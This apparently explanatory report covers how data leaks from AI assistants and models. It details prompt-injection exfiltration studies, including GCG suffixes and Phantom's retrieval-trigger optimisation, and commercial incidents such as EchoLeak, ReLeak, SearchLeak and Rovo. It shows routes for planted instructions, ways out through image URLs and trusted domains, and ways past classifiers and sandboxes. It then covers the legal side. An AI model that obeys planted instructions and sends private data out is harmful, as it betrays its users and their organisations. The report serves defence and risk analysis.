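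A company can instead have a second model judge each query before the search. In the same tests, this blocked nearly every attack that contained a command to copy, but not IKEA, whose questions show no intent to copy. The second model also has to check specifically for extraction. When Coşğun and colleagues added Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier, to their five systems, SNAPRAG still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the stores' contents.

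A system can also discard passages whose similarity to the query is below a threshold, even if they are among the top *k*. In the leave example, a threshold of 0.5 would have kept the salary bands out of the context. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found this the most protective of the four defences they tried. A threshold of 0.3 sharply reduced what the gibberish and random queries retrieved, but it had little effect on IKEA because IKEA's questions resemble the stored text. At 0.5 and above, almost every attack failed, but the system also missed many passages that honest users needed.

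Zeng and colleagues found that summarising the retrieved passages before the main model sees them roughly halved leakage when the attacker was not after anything specific. When the attacker wanted contact details from emails, summarising increased the number leaked, because a good summary keeps the details that the query asks about.

Copying is easier to detect here than with memorised text, because the software only has to compare the answer with the passages it has just supplied. But PLeak got past a filter for exact copies by changing the form of the output, and a paraphrase shares few long runs of words with its source. Many assistants are also supposed to quote, for example when an employee asks what a policy says, so a limit on the length of quotations would be more practical than a ban.

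### Retrieving only what the user may read

All these defences try to stop the model from revealing a passage that is already in its context. Permission-aware retrieval keeps the passage out. Each stored passage carries the access rights of the document it came from, and the software searches only the passages that this user may open:

context = the top *k* passages among those that user *u* may read

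If the employee in the example is not allowed to see salary bands, that passage never reaches the model, so no string, however well optimised, can make the model copy it. A successful attack gives her only text that she could have opened herself. This protection does not depend on the model resisting attacks. Fine-tuning does not allow this separation, because every user of a fine-tuned model queries the same weights.

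The search software has to check access rights using the user's login. If the model decides who may see what, an attacker can try to persuade it to grant access. Answers that the software saves for reuse need the same check, or a clerk could receive one written for a director. The index must also keep access rights current. If it updates them once a week, someone who loses access to a file on Monday might still be able to query it on Friday.

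The protection also depends on how well the permissions are set. Many companies have sensitive files that all staff can open but few know about. An assistant that searches by meaning will find these files for anyone who asks a related question, even without an attack. A company should review its permissions before it connects the document store to the assistant.

Permission-aware retrieval does not protect the system prompt, which is in every user's context. It also does not stop an attacker from using another person's access, for example by planting instructions in a document that an assistant reads for an authorised employee.

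### Stores shared with customers

A customer-service assistant may draw on customer records and on general material such as manuals and troubleshooting guides. Access rights work well for the records because the software can restrict each search to the logged-in customer's account. A public chatbot with no login cannot do this, so its store should contain no customer records.

Every customer has the same rights to the general material, so the filter lets all of it through. A competitor could still copy the whole collection. The company may be happy for customers to read any one answer, but it may have spent years assembling thousands of them. Internal notes can also end up in the collection by accident, for instance when someone uploads a manual with an engineer's comments still attached.

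Query limits are most useful against this kind of copying. At 50 queries a day, SNAPRAG would need 4 to 20 days to copy half of a 1,000-passage store using one account. With ten accounts it would need two days at most, so the limit should apply to the combined queries of linked accounts. The company can also look for accounts whose questions range steadily across the whole store, since a real customer usually asks about one product or problem. A patient attacker who asks ordinary questions from many accounts could still get most of the content, so a company should leave out of the store any material that would seriously harm the business if a competitor read it.

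## Adversarial strings planted in documents that an assistant reads

Permission-aware retrieval limits an assistant to the files its user may open, but those usually include messages from strangers. An outsider can therefore attempt prompt injection by emailing instructions to an employee, whose assistant may retrieve the message along with her own files and follow the instructions.

The attacker can get the data out through the assistant's tools, such as a function that sends an email or fetches a web page. The operator's instructions describe these tools to the model. When the model writes a call in the right format, the software runs it with whatever values the model filled in, which can include private data.

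### A suffix added to an injected instruction

In *A Brief Exploration of Data Exfiltration using GCG Suffixes*, Valbuena (2024), then an intern on Microsoft's AI Red Team, tested whether suffixes help with this kind of theft. He gave Phi-3-mini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a system prompt describing a tool that sends text to an internet address. The prompt also contained a dummy credential and an instruction never to share it.

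Each test combined an ordinary task with outside text that contained an instruction to send the credential. Some tests used the instruction alone, and others added a GCG suffix after it. Valbuena had computed five suffixes on Llama 2, so the experiment depended on the suffixes transferring to other models.

An attempt succeeded only if the reply contained a correctly formed Python call to the tool, with the credential as the text and the right address as the destination. A small program searched the replies for such calls and ran them, sending the credential to a local server that stood in for the attacker's. In the sample GPT-3.5 reply that Valbuena prints, the model explains how to write the call and uses the real credential in its example, which the program would run like any other call.

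GPT-3.5 leaked the credential in 16% of trials. Adding a suffix made leaks 20% more likely on GPT-3.5 and 47% less likely on Phi-3-mini. GPT-4o never leaked the credential. The 20% must be a relative increase, because a rate of 16% can't have risen by 20 percentage points. If 16% is the rate with the suffix, the rate without it was about 13%. Valbuena does not give the number of trials, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

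The gain also depended on which calls Valbuena counted. GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-mini often wrote the call in JSON, although the system prompt showed only Python. When Valbuena counted JSON calls as well, GPT-3.5 leaked equally often with and without a suffix. The suffix therefore seems to have changed the format of the calls without making leaks more likely. The gain of nearly 20% applies only to software that accepts Python calls and ignores JSON. Valbuena suspects that models mostly learn to write tool calls in JSON. If so, the count that includes JSON better reflects real systems.

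The suffixes were also poorly suited to the task. GCG usually targets a phrase that agrees to a request, which doesn't help a model fill in a tool call correctly. An attacker could search for a string that makes the model produce the call itself, but that string would probably transfer poorly to a recent commercial model, as Hofer and colleagues' hijacking strings did.

Valbuena recommended more complex models as one defence because GPT-4o had resisted every attempt. Results from three models are weak evidence for that recommendation, and later attacks on commercial assistants suggest that a capable model is not enough protection.

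### Getting a planted passage retrieved

Valbuena placed the hostile text directly in the context window. In a RAG system, a planted document must first rank high enough for the search software to retrieve it. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) presents a passage that the software retrieves only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as a brand or a person's name. The passage combines a string aimed at the search software, a string aimed at the language model, and a command in plain English.

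A token search finds the first string by lowering this loss:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ [sim(*p*, *q*) − sim(*p*, *q* + trigger)], summed over *n* ordinary questions *q*

Here *p* is the planted passage and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. If the passage scores 0.3 on average against ordinary questions and 0.7 once they contain the trigger, the loss is −0.4. A lower loss means the trigger raises the similarity more. Repeating the trigger word did not work because the passage never ranked high enough. With the optimised string, the software failed to retrieve the passage for at most 10.7% of the questions in the main tests.

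The team found the second string with a variant of GCG that changes several tokens at once and needs fewer trial runs. Its value depended on what the attacker wanted the model to do:

| Attacker's goal | Model | Command alone | Command and optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the retrieved text to an outsider | Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 64.0% |
| Attack the reputation of a brand or person | Vicuna 7B | 47.5% | 86.2% |
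| Insult the user | Vicuna 7B | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 28.0% |

The second row averages three triggers. The models refused to write insults and threats without the optimised string. Sending an email is an ordinary task for an assistant, so the plain command usually worked on its own. In three email runs of 25 questions each, the string raised the number of successes from 41 to 48 out of 75, a difference that could be due to chance.

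The string also worked much better as a prefix than as a suffix. In the reputation attacks on Vicuna, the success rate was 81% to 89% when the string came before the command and 40% to 48% when it came after. For two of the three triggers, adding the string after the command worked worse than the command alone, much as with Valbuena's suffixes on Phi-3-mini.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the attack on ChatRTX, an Nvidia application that answers questions about the files on a user's computer. They didn't know which embedding model it used, so they used a public one to find the retrieval string. They loaded the application with Enron emails, added one planted document and chose "credit" as the trigger. When a question contained that word, ChatRTX retrieved the document and printed its entire context, including the emails. The planted document used a plain command to make the language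 model do this, rather than an adversarial string.

The emails appeared on the user's own screen, so nothing reached an outsider. To send them out, an attacker would need a tool such as the email function in the Llama 3 test. The ChatRTX result is also a demonstration, with no success rate reported. In tests of larger commercial models, the team tried only to make the model decline to answer, again with a plain command. The command worked for 51% to 68% of questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% on GPT-4.

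The optimisation aimed at the search software therefore mattered most for data theft. An attacker may not need even that, because the software can retrieve an unoptimised message if it covers a subject that employees often ask about.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

The best-known attack of this kind on a commercial product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails, chats and files. Aim Labs, the research team of a security firm, told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public register of security flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

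The attacker sent the victim one crafted email. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or do anything else unusual. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained that the email's instructions led Copilot to put private data into a web address, so a request for that address carried the data to the attacker's server. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context. The automated summary in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists past chats, Teams conversations and documents from OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services.

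In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past two of Microsoft's existing defences, first a classifier designed to recognise injected instructions and then a measure that removes links. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

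The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on December 3, 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that could remain unread. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the hidden instructions. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three ways the data got out:

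- Copilot put the data into the address of an image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data directly, despite a block that should have cut the code off from the network.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on September 17, the file flaw on November 11 and the image flaw on November 15. Cato knows of no exploitation of the flaws. Copilot could do more than in 2025, and the researchers had extracted data through its ability to write files and run code.

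### Other attacks on company assistants in 2026

Instructions can also arrive in a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that contained a prompt. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt with her access rights and could search her mailbox, calendar and company files, including any security codes and salary information.

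Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's answers only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so by then it had already requested the image and sent the data. The request went to Bing, which the browser trusted, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. Varonis published this account in June, five months before Microsoft closed the Bing route in ReLeak.

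Most of these attacks carry out instructions fixed in advance. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an outsider a live connection to an employee's Copilot session. The outsider could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next. This combines prompt injection with the repeated querying that attackers use to empty a document store, but the queries run with the employee's access rights.

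Other companies' assistants had similar problems. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. The attack sent project tickets and internal documents to the attacker, despite the controls organisations can place on Rovo's web searches. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian has fixed a separate flaw that let a single crafted link make Rovo leak company data.

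Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, has collected many more demonstrations. The following five show how often the data left through a service that the software was set up to trust:

| Product | What could leak | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Email addresses of potential customers | An image from a trusted domain that had expired and that the researchers had registered |
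| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Code and cloud passwords | A trusted website where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Dozens of emails, some financial, legal or medical | An image request that submitted data to the attacker's Google Form |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Any file the assistant could see | An upload to the attacker's own account with Anthropic |
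| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Files in OneDrive | Images in emails that the assistant sent to the user's own inbox |

### Why plain language was enough

None of the accounts of these product attacks describes an optimised string. The published prompts for SearchLeak, Agentforce and Antigravity are in ordinary English. The accounts of EchoLeak and ReLeak mention hidden instructions but no computer search for tokens. Because these are demonstrations by security researchers, they don't rule out criminals using optimised strings, but they show that attacks can work without them.

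An adversarial suffix helps most when a model would otherwise refuse. These attacks ask for searches, summaries, links and images, which an assistant normally produces. If the model does recognise a request as theft, different wording may be enough to avoid a refusal. Models often refuse to steal passwords for online services, so researchers attacking the coding tool Cursor in 2025 gave the password a harmless name and described what it looked like. The assistant sometimes found it and sent it out. Willison recounts this case too. A readable instruction also has an advantage over a suffix because a perplexity filter could catch gibberish in an email.

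### Removing one of three conditions

Willison argues that an assistant is open to this kind of theft when it meets three conditions:

1. It has access to private data.
2. It reads content that an attacker could have written.
3. It has some way to send data out.

He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three. He thinks detecting hostile instructions is not reliable enough, because an attacker can keep trying. Even if a classifier catches 99% of hostile emails, an attacker who sends 100 different ones will probably get at least one past it. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection, for example, did not stop EchoLeak in 2025 or any of the three ReLeak attacks in 2026. A classifier is still worth having because it can block careless attacks, but a company should not rely on it alone.

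Of the conditions these attacks need, a way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Companies can block the assistant's interface from loading images or opening links except from approved domains. This works only if no approved domain can pass data to an outsider, and Bing, Google Forms and Anthropic's file service all could. After the Agentforce attack, Salesforce corrected its list and added a mechanism that stops the assistant from producing links to untrusted sites. The block also has to take effect before the browser displays any part of an answer, or an attacker could get around it by repeating SearchLeak's timing trick.

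Anthropic took a stricter approach with the tool that lets Claude read web pages. In the chat product, Claude may open only exact addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned. If an injected instruction causes Claude to add private data to an address, the software will therefore block the altered address. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

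The first version also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened, which a researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited in 2026. A hostile page offered a separate link for each letter, so Claude could spell out the user's name by following links. Each choice among 26 links reveals log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, even though Claude never composes an address. The attack obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

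The rule protects developers who build their own software on Claude less well. Willison pointed out when the tool appeared in 2025 that it accepts any address in a user's message, and many applications paste emails or other outside text into that message. Developers can instead restrict the tool to a list of approved domains, but they again need to check what each domain allows.

Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message can also help keep data from leaving, but exceptions can make this control ineffective. Copilot Cowork could send emails to its own user without approval. Although these emails stayed in her inbox, opening one loaded images from outside servers, and the image requests could carry links for downloading her files.

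Keeping out untrusted content is harder, because it arrives in emails, support tickets, sales enquiries and web pages that the assistant is supposed to read. For document stores, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest strictly controlling who can add files and checking where each file came from. This would stop many planted documents but would also exclude useful material.

They also point to a method that answers the question separately from each retrieved document and then combines the answers. It has a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of planted passages, but it takes more computing and probably makes the answers less useful. It could also help against data theft, because the model would read the planted passage without seeing the other retrieved documents. This would not be enough if the model could still call a search tool while reading the passage, because the injected instruction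 could then make it fetch the private data.

The remaining condition is access to private data. An assistant that answers questions about mail from strangers doesn't need the company's salary files, so the company can use one that can't open them. Ordinary access rights don't impose this limit. In SearchLeak, Copilot worked with everything the victim could open, so an attack on a senior manager would have exposed more than an attack on a clerk. Willison advises giving coding assistants only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can do little with a stolen password.

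## How company data gets into training sets, and what follows legally if it leaks

Attacks on a live assistant take files that a company has chosen to connect to it. But a company may not know that its text is in a model's weights, because the text can get there through a public web page, an employee's chatbot account or a supplier. How the text got there affects the company's legal position after a leak.

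### Published by mistake

Developers gather much of their pretraining data by scraping, which means copying public web pages and code in bulk. The copies include files that someone published by accident, and some of these contain credentials, the keys and passwords that programs use to log in to other services. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026), a June 2026 report from the security firm Truffle Security, describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open training data. Across the 187 million files, the scan found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

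The firm checked that each credential worked and read only metadata, such as the size of a database. It found 8,557 keys to Google cloud accounts, 8,594 database logins and 223 GitHub tokens that allowed changes to the code in their owners' repositories. Many of the databases seem to have been tutorials or side projects, and the median database of the most common type held only 2.8 megabytes. But one credential gave access to personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

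Credentials in a dataset don't necessarily end up in a model. Developers may never have trained a model on some of these datasets, they often filter their data, and a model usually doesn't retain a random string that appears only once in its training data. When Zhao and colleagues attacked three deployed models, they obtained six genuine keys. A thief doesn't need a model to find the credentials, since anyone can download the dataset and search it.

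The scan also covered only credentials. Software can recognise a key by its format and test it by logging in, but it can't distinguish a confidential contract from a published one. The number of leaked business documents in the same files is therefore unknown.

### Pasted into a chatbot

One of the keys that Truffle Security found belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Other users then copied the collection, so the key appeared about 18 times. A developer who trained on several of these copies without removing duplicates would make the key much easier to extract.

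The best-known case of staff pasting company text into a chatbot is Samsung's. In spring 2023, the South Korean press reported three incidents in its semiconductor business, within weeks of the company allowing ChatGPT there. Two employees had entered source code, and a third had entered a meeting transcript to generate minutes. Samsung restricted and then banned such tools. At the time, OpenAI could train on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. The episode proves that confidential text reached OpenAI's servers, but not that OpenAI trained on it, that a model memorised it or that anyone else obtained it.

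In January 2023, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had told staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information, adding that she had already seen answers that closely matched existing Amazon material. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and nearly all of its training data dated from 2021 or earlier, so text that Amazon staff had recently pasted into it is unlikely to be the cause. The material might already have been public, or the model might have produced a standard solution to a common problem. To distinguish between these explanations, Amazon would have needed to compare the answers with its documents word for word, check whether the documents had ever been online, and run the same comparison on documents that the model could not have seen.

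### What providers may do with a conversation

Whether pasted text can enter a training set depends on the type of account. These were the main terms in late 2025:

| Provider | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on conversations unless the user turns this off; removes deleted chats within about 30 days | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Trains on conversations if the user's setting allows it, and may then keep them for up to five years; otherwise about 30 days | No training by default |
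| Google (Gemini) | May train on conversations while the activity setting is on; keeps them for 18 months by default, or up to three years if a human reviewer has read them | No training of general models without permission |

Providers revise these terms often. Anthropic started training on consumer chats with its 2025 update. A company should check the current terms for each product its staff use, because consumer terms apply to personal accounts even when employees use them for company work.

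A ban on training doesn't stop the provider from storing the text, and stored text can leak or become evidence. In the lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the company had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had no part in the dispute (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining regurgitation*).

### Fine-tuning and suppliers

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, it knows which records it used and can decide who may query the model. It loses much of that control if a supplier does the training. If a software firm or consultancy trains one model on several clients' records, one client could extract another's data with an ordinary login.

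A company can easily miss that it has given a supplier permission to train on its data. In May 2024, customers of the workplace chat service Slack noticed that its terms let it train machine-learning models on their messages unless an administrator opted out by email. Slack replied that the models were for tasks such as recommending channels, and that it did not build them in a way that could reproduce customers' data. A model that ranks channels can't output the text of a message. A contract should therefore specify what kind of model a supplier may train, who else will use it, and what happens to the model and the client's files when the contract ends.

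### Whether leaked text is still a trade secret

American and European law define a trade secret in similar terms. The information must not be generally known or easy for others in the field to obtain, it must have value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. If a model has memorised the information, the first and third conditions are in doubt.

Neither the Samsung nor the Amazon episode is a confirmed case of a trade secret recovered from a model's weights. Nasr, Ahmed, Zhao and their colleagues did not confirm one in their experiments on commercial models either, because they could verify only text that they could find elsewhere. Older court cases about websites and software give some guidance on the legal consequences of such a leak.

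In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court held that posting a trade secret on the internet doesn't necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure, brief or otherwise limited. The secret in that case had probably lost its protection because people had copied it so quickly and widely. Under this reasoning, a text is still obscure if a model produces it only after thousands of attempts, and only for someone who already has the preceding page. Even a competitor who saw it would have trouble telling whether the model had made it up. If the model gives the text to anyone who asks a plain question, the secret is probably gone. The owner of a leaked web page can also have it taken down within days, but nobody can easily remove a text from weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

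Pasting a trade secret into a chatbot could itself end the secret's legal protection. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A defendant could argue that a consumer chatbot provider, whose terms allow training and human review, has no such duty. The owner could answer that the provider promised some privacy, that the employee who pasted the secret broke company rules, and that competitors never learned the information. A business contract that requires confidentiality and prohibits training on the data avoids most of this dispute.

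The measures need only be reasonable, so one employee's mistake doesn't automatically end protection. A court would probably ask whether the company had told staff which tools they could use, provided a business account, restricted access to the most valuable files and bound its suppliers to confidentiality. It might also consider which attacks were widely known. A company could hardly call its measures reasonable if it put a secret formula in a public chatbot's document store and relied on an instruction not to reveal it.

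To win a case against someone who extracted the secret, the owner must also show that the person used improper means. American law doesn't count reverse engineering as improper, and European law allows people to study and test a product on public sale. An attacker who probed a freely downloadable model might rely on these rules. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. That reasoning would help a company whose competitor had extracted large amounts of data from its customer-service chatbot. A developer that trained on the secret without reason to know it was a trade secret would usually not be liable for misappropriating it.

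### When a model counts as anonymous

If the leaked records concern customers or staff, data protection law applies as well. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must normally tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law may also cover the model before any leak, depending on whether the model itself contains personal data.

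Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it doesn't, because a language model stores fragments of words and relations between them rather than records about people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different view that December. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that a model contains parameters instead of separate records, but holds that these may still retain the original information in another form. Regulators should therefore decide case by case, and a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the data:

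- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they were trying to.

The test covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider the training data, how the company releases the model, the cost and time of an attack, and the available technology. They should also consider people who were never supposed to have access. The EDPB cites research on extraction attacks against GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

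The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", but even a small chance per query adds up over many queries. The fine-tuned models that completed at least a third of the Enron phone numbers would almost certainly fail the test if attackers could plausibly get the text that came before the numbers. According to the EDPB, a model designed to answer questions about the people in its training data fails by definition, so a company can't call a fine-tuned customer-lookup bot anonymous.

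The EDPB also considered what happens if a developer used personal data unlawfully to train a model. If the data remains in the model and another company deploys the model, regulators should ask whether that company appropriately checked how it was trained. If the developer made the model anonymous, the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use. This gives developers a reason to invest in differential privacy and extraction tests, which can provide evidence of anonymity. The opinion doesn't protect company secrets unless they contain personal data, which a formula or a price list usually doesn't.

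### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright also protects many internal documents, and it prohibits unauthorised copying whether or not the text is secret. A model that outputs a long passage from such a document has produced a copy of it. It is less clear whether the model's weights were already a copy. If they were, the developer could infringe merely by keeping or distributing the model.

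Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a model that has memorised a text is a "copy" of it under US copyright law, though not necessarily an unlawful one. They define a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. On this view, memorisation happens during training, and a prompt only reveals it.

When the *New York Times* showed that GPT-4 could reproduce its articles, OpenAI blamed the prompts and called the newspaper's use of the model adversarial. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount a similar argument, made as a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen, that a toothpick contains any newspaper article if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the number into words. They reply that a model differs from a toothpick because training makes it much better at producing some texts than others.

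The experiments with optimised prompts partly support both arguments. A prompt that forces out a random string carries the information in that string itself, but a very short prompt that yields a much longer text does not.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) accepts that a model encodes information about its training data, but argues that this doesn't legally make the model a database or a copy.

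Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, take a middle position. They think that under current law, American courts would most likely find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this result unsatisfying as policy. Under this approach, a novel that a model recites on request would count as a copy, but a report that appears once in a trillion attempts would not. Cooper is a co-author of both papers, and Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases.

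In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley said he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one. This matters because if judges decide that it contains a copy, a claimant could ask them to order the model's destruction, and filtering its output might not be enough to prevent that.

### The courts disagree

In November 2025, two European courts gave opposite answers, within days of each other, on whether a model's weights contain or reproduce protected works. In London, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the High Court held that the weights do neither.

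In Munich, the music rights society GEMA won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics. The judges considered the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters and thought it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works in detail, according to the translated passages in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, which is computer analysis to find patterns. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted this exception for preparing the training data but not for memorisation in the model. The ruling is a first-instance decision, and an appeal is pending, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

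Critics dispute both the evidence and the law. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that the evidence was about ChatGPT's output, and that the court used it to make assumptions about the parameters. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the judges treated an unintended side effect of training as copying and so undermined the mining exception. The first criticism is weaker than it looks, because if a model reproduces lyrics in response to a simple question, without searching the web, the words must come from the weights. It is still open to argument whether the law should call that a copy.

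In July 2026, the same Munich court extended its reasoning to music in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in compressed and slightly inexact form. Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the outputs by repeating its prompts. Conventus Law reports that the judges answered that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. They defined steering as using suggestive prompts to push the model towards a particular result.

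The judges' view of repetition matches the mathematics of repeated sampling. Their definition of steering could be a problem for a claimant who relies on an adversarial suffix, because the search for a suffix is designed to push the model towards a chosen output. A company trying to prove memorisation in a Munich court would do better with plain prompts. If it had to use an optimised prompt, it should at least report the text's compression ratio alongside those of control texts.

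The Court of Justice of the European Union has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, which a Hungarian web publisher brought against Google. At the hearing, Google's lawyer conceded that nobody can completely rule out memorisation but said there was no evidence of it in this case, as Hong reported for Courthouse News. On November 3, 2026, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the judges leave the questions about training unanswered, because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the copyright exception for text and data mining generally permits training, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

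The mining exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access. A developer that trained on stolen files could hardly rely on it, but one that scraped a document from a public page might, even if the owner posted it by mistake. Owners can also opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*), but a company that doesn't know its files are online is unlikely to do so.

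Szpunar gave more attention to answers based on retrieved articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) lists two factors: whether the chatbot got around a technical barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's wording or form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts alone is allowed. The provider is responsible for such copying if it is part of the provider's business model or if the provider hasn't taken effective measures against it.

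Copyright does not protect facts, so it offers limited help to a company whose own data leaks. It may protect the wording of a strategy paper, but not the prices, customer names or test results in it. In the United States, the owner of a domestic work must also register it before suing, and companies rarely register internal documents. For most confidential information, trade secret law and contracts offer better protection.

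### How often it happens in practice

The most detailed figures on leakage in ordinary use come from the *New York Times* litigation. In court filings of September 4, 2026, OpenAI's expert reported that the 20 million conversations contained 24 cases of verbatim copying from the publishers' works, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in the conversations. They then sent more than 250 million prompts to non-public models and other versions outside the usual product. According to Rijo's account of the filings, even these prompts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

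OpenAI can use these numbers to argue that its customers almost never receive a copied article, and the publishers can use them to argue that the articles are still in the weights. Neither rate is a direct estimate of the risk to a company's confidential report. Widely copied news articles are easier to extract than a report that appeared online once, and the ordinary-use rate reflects people who, unlike a thief, mostly weren't looking for the text.
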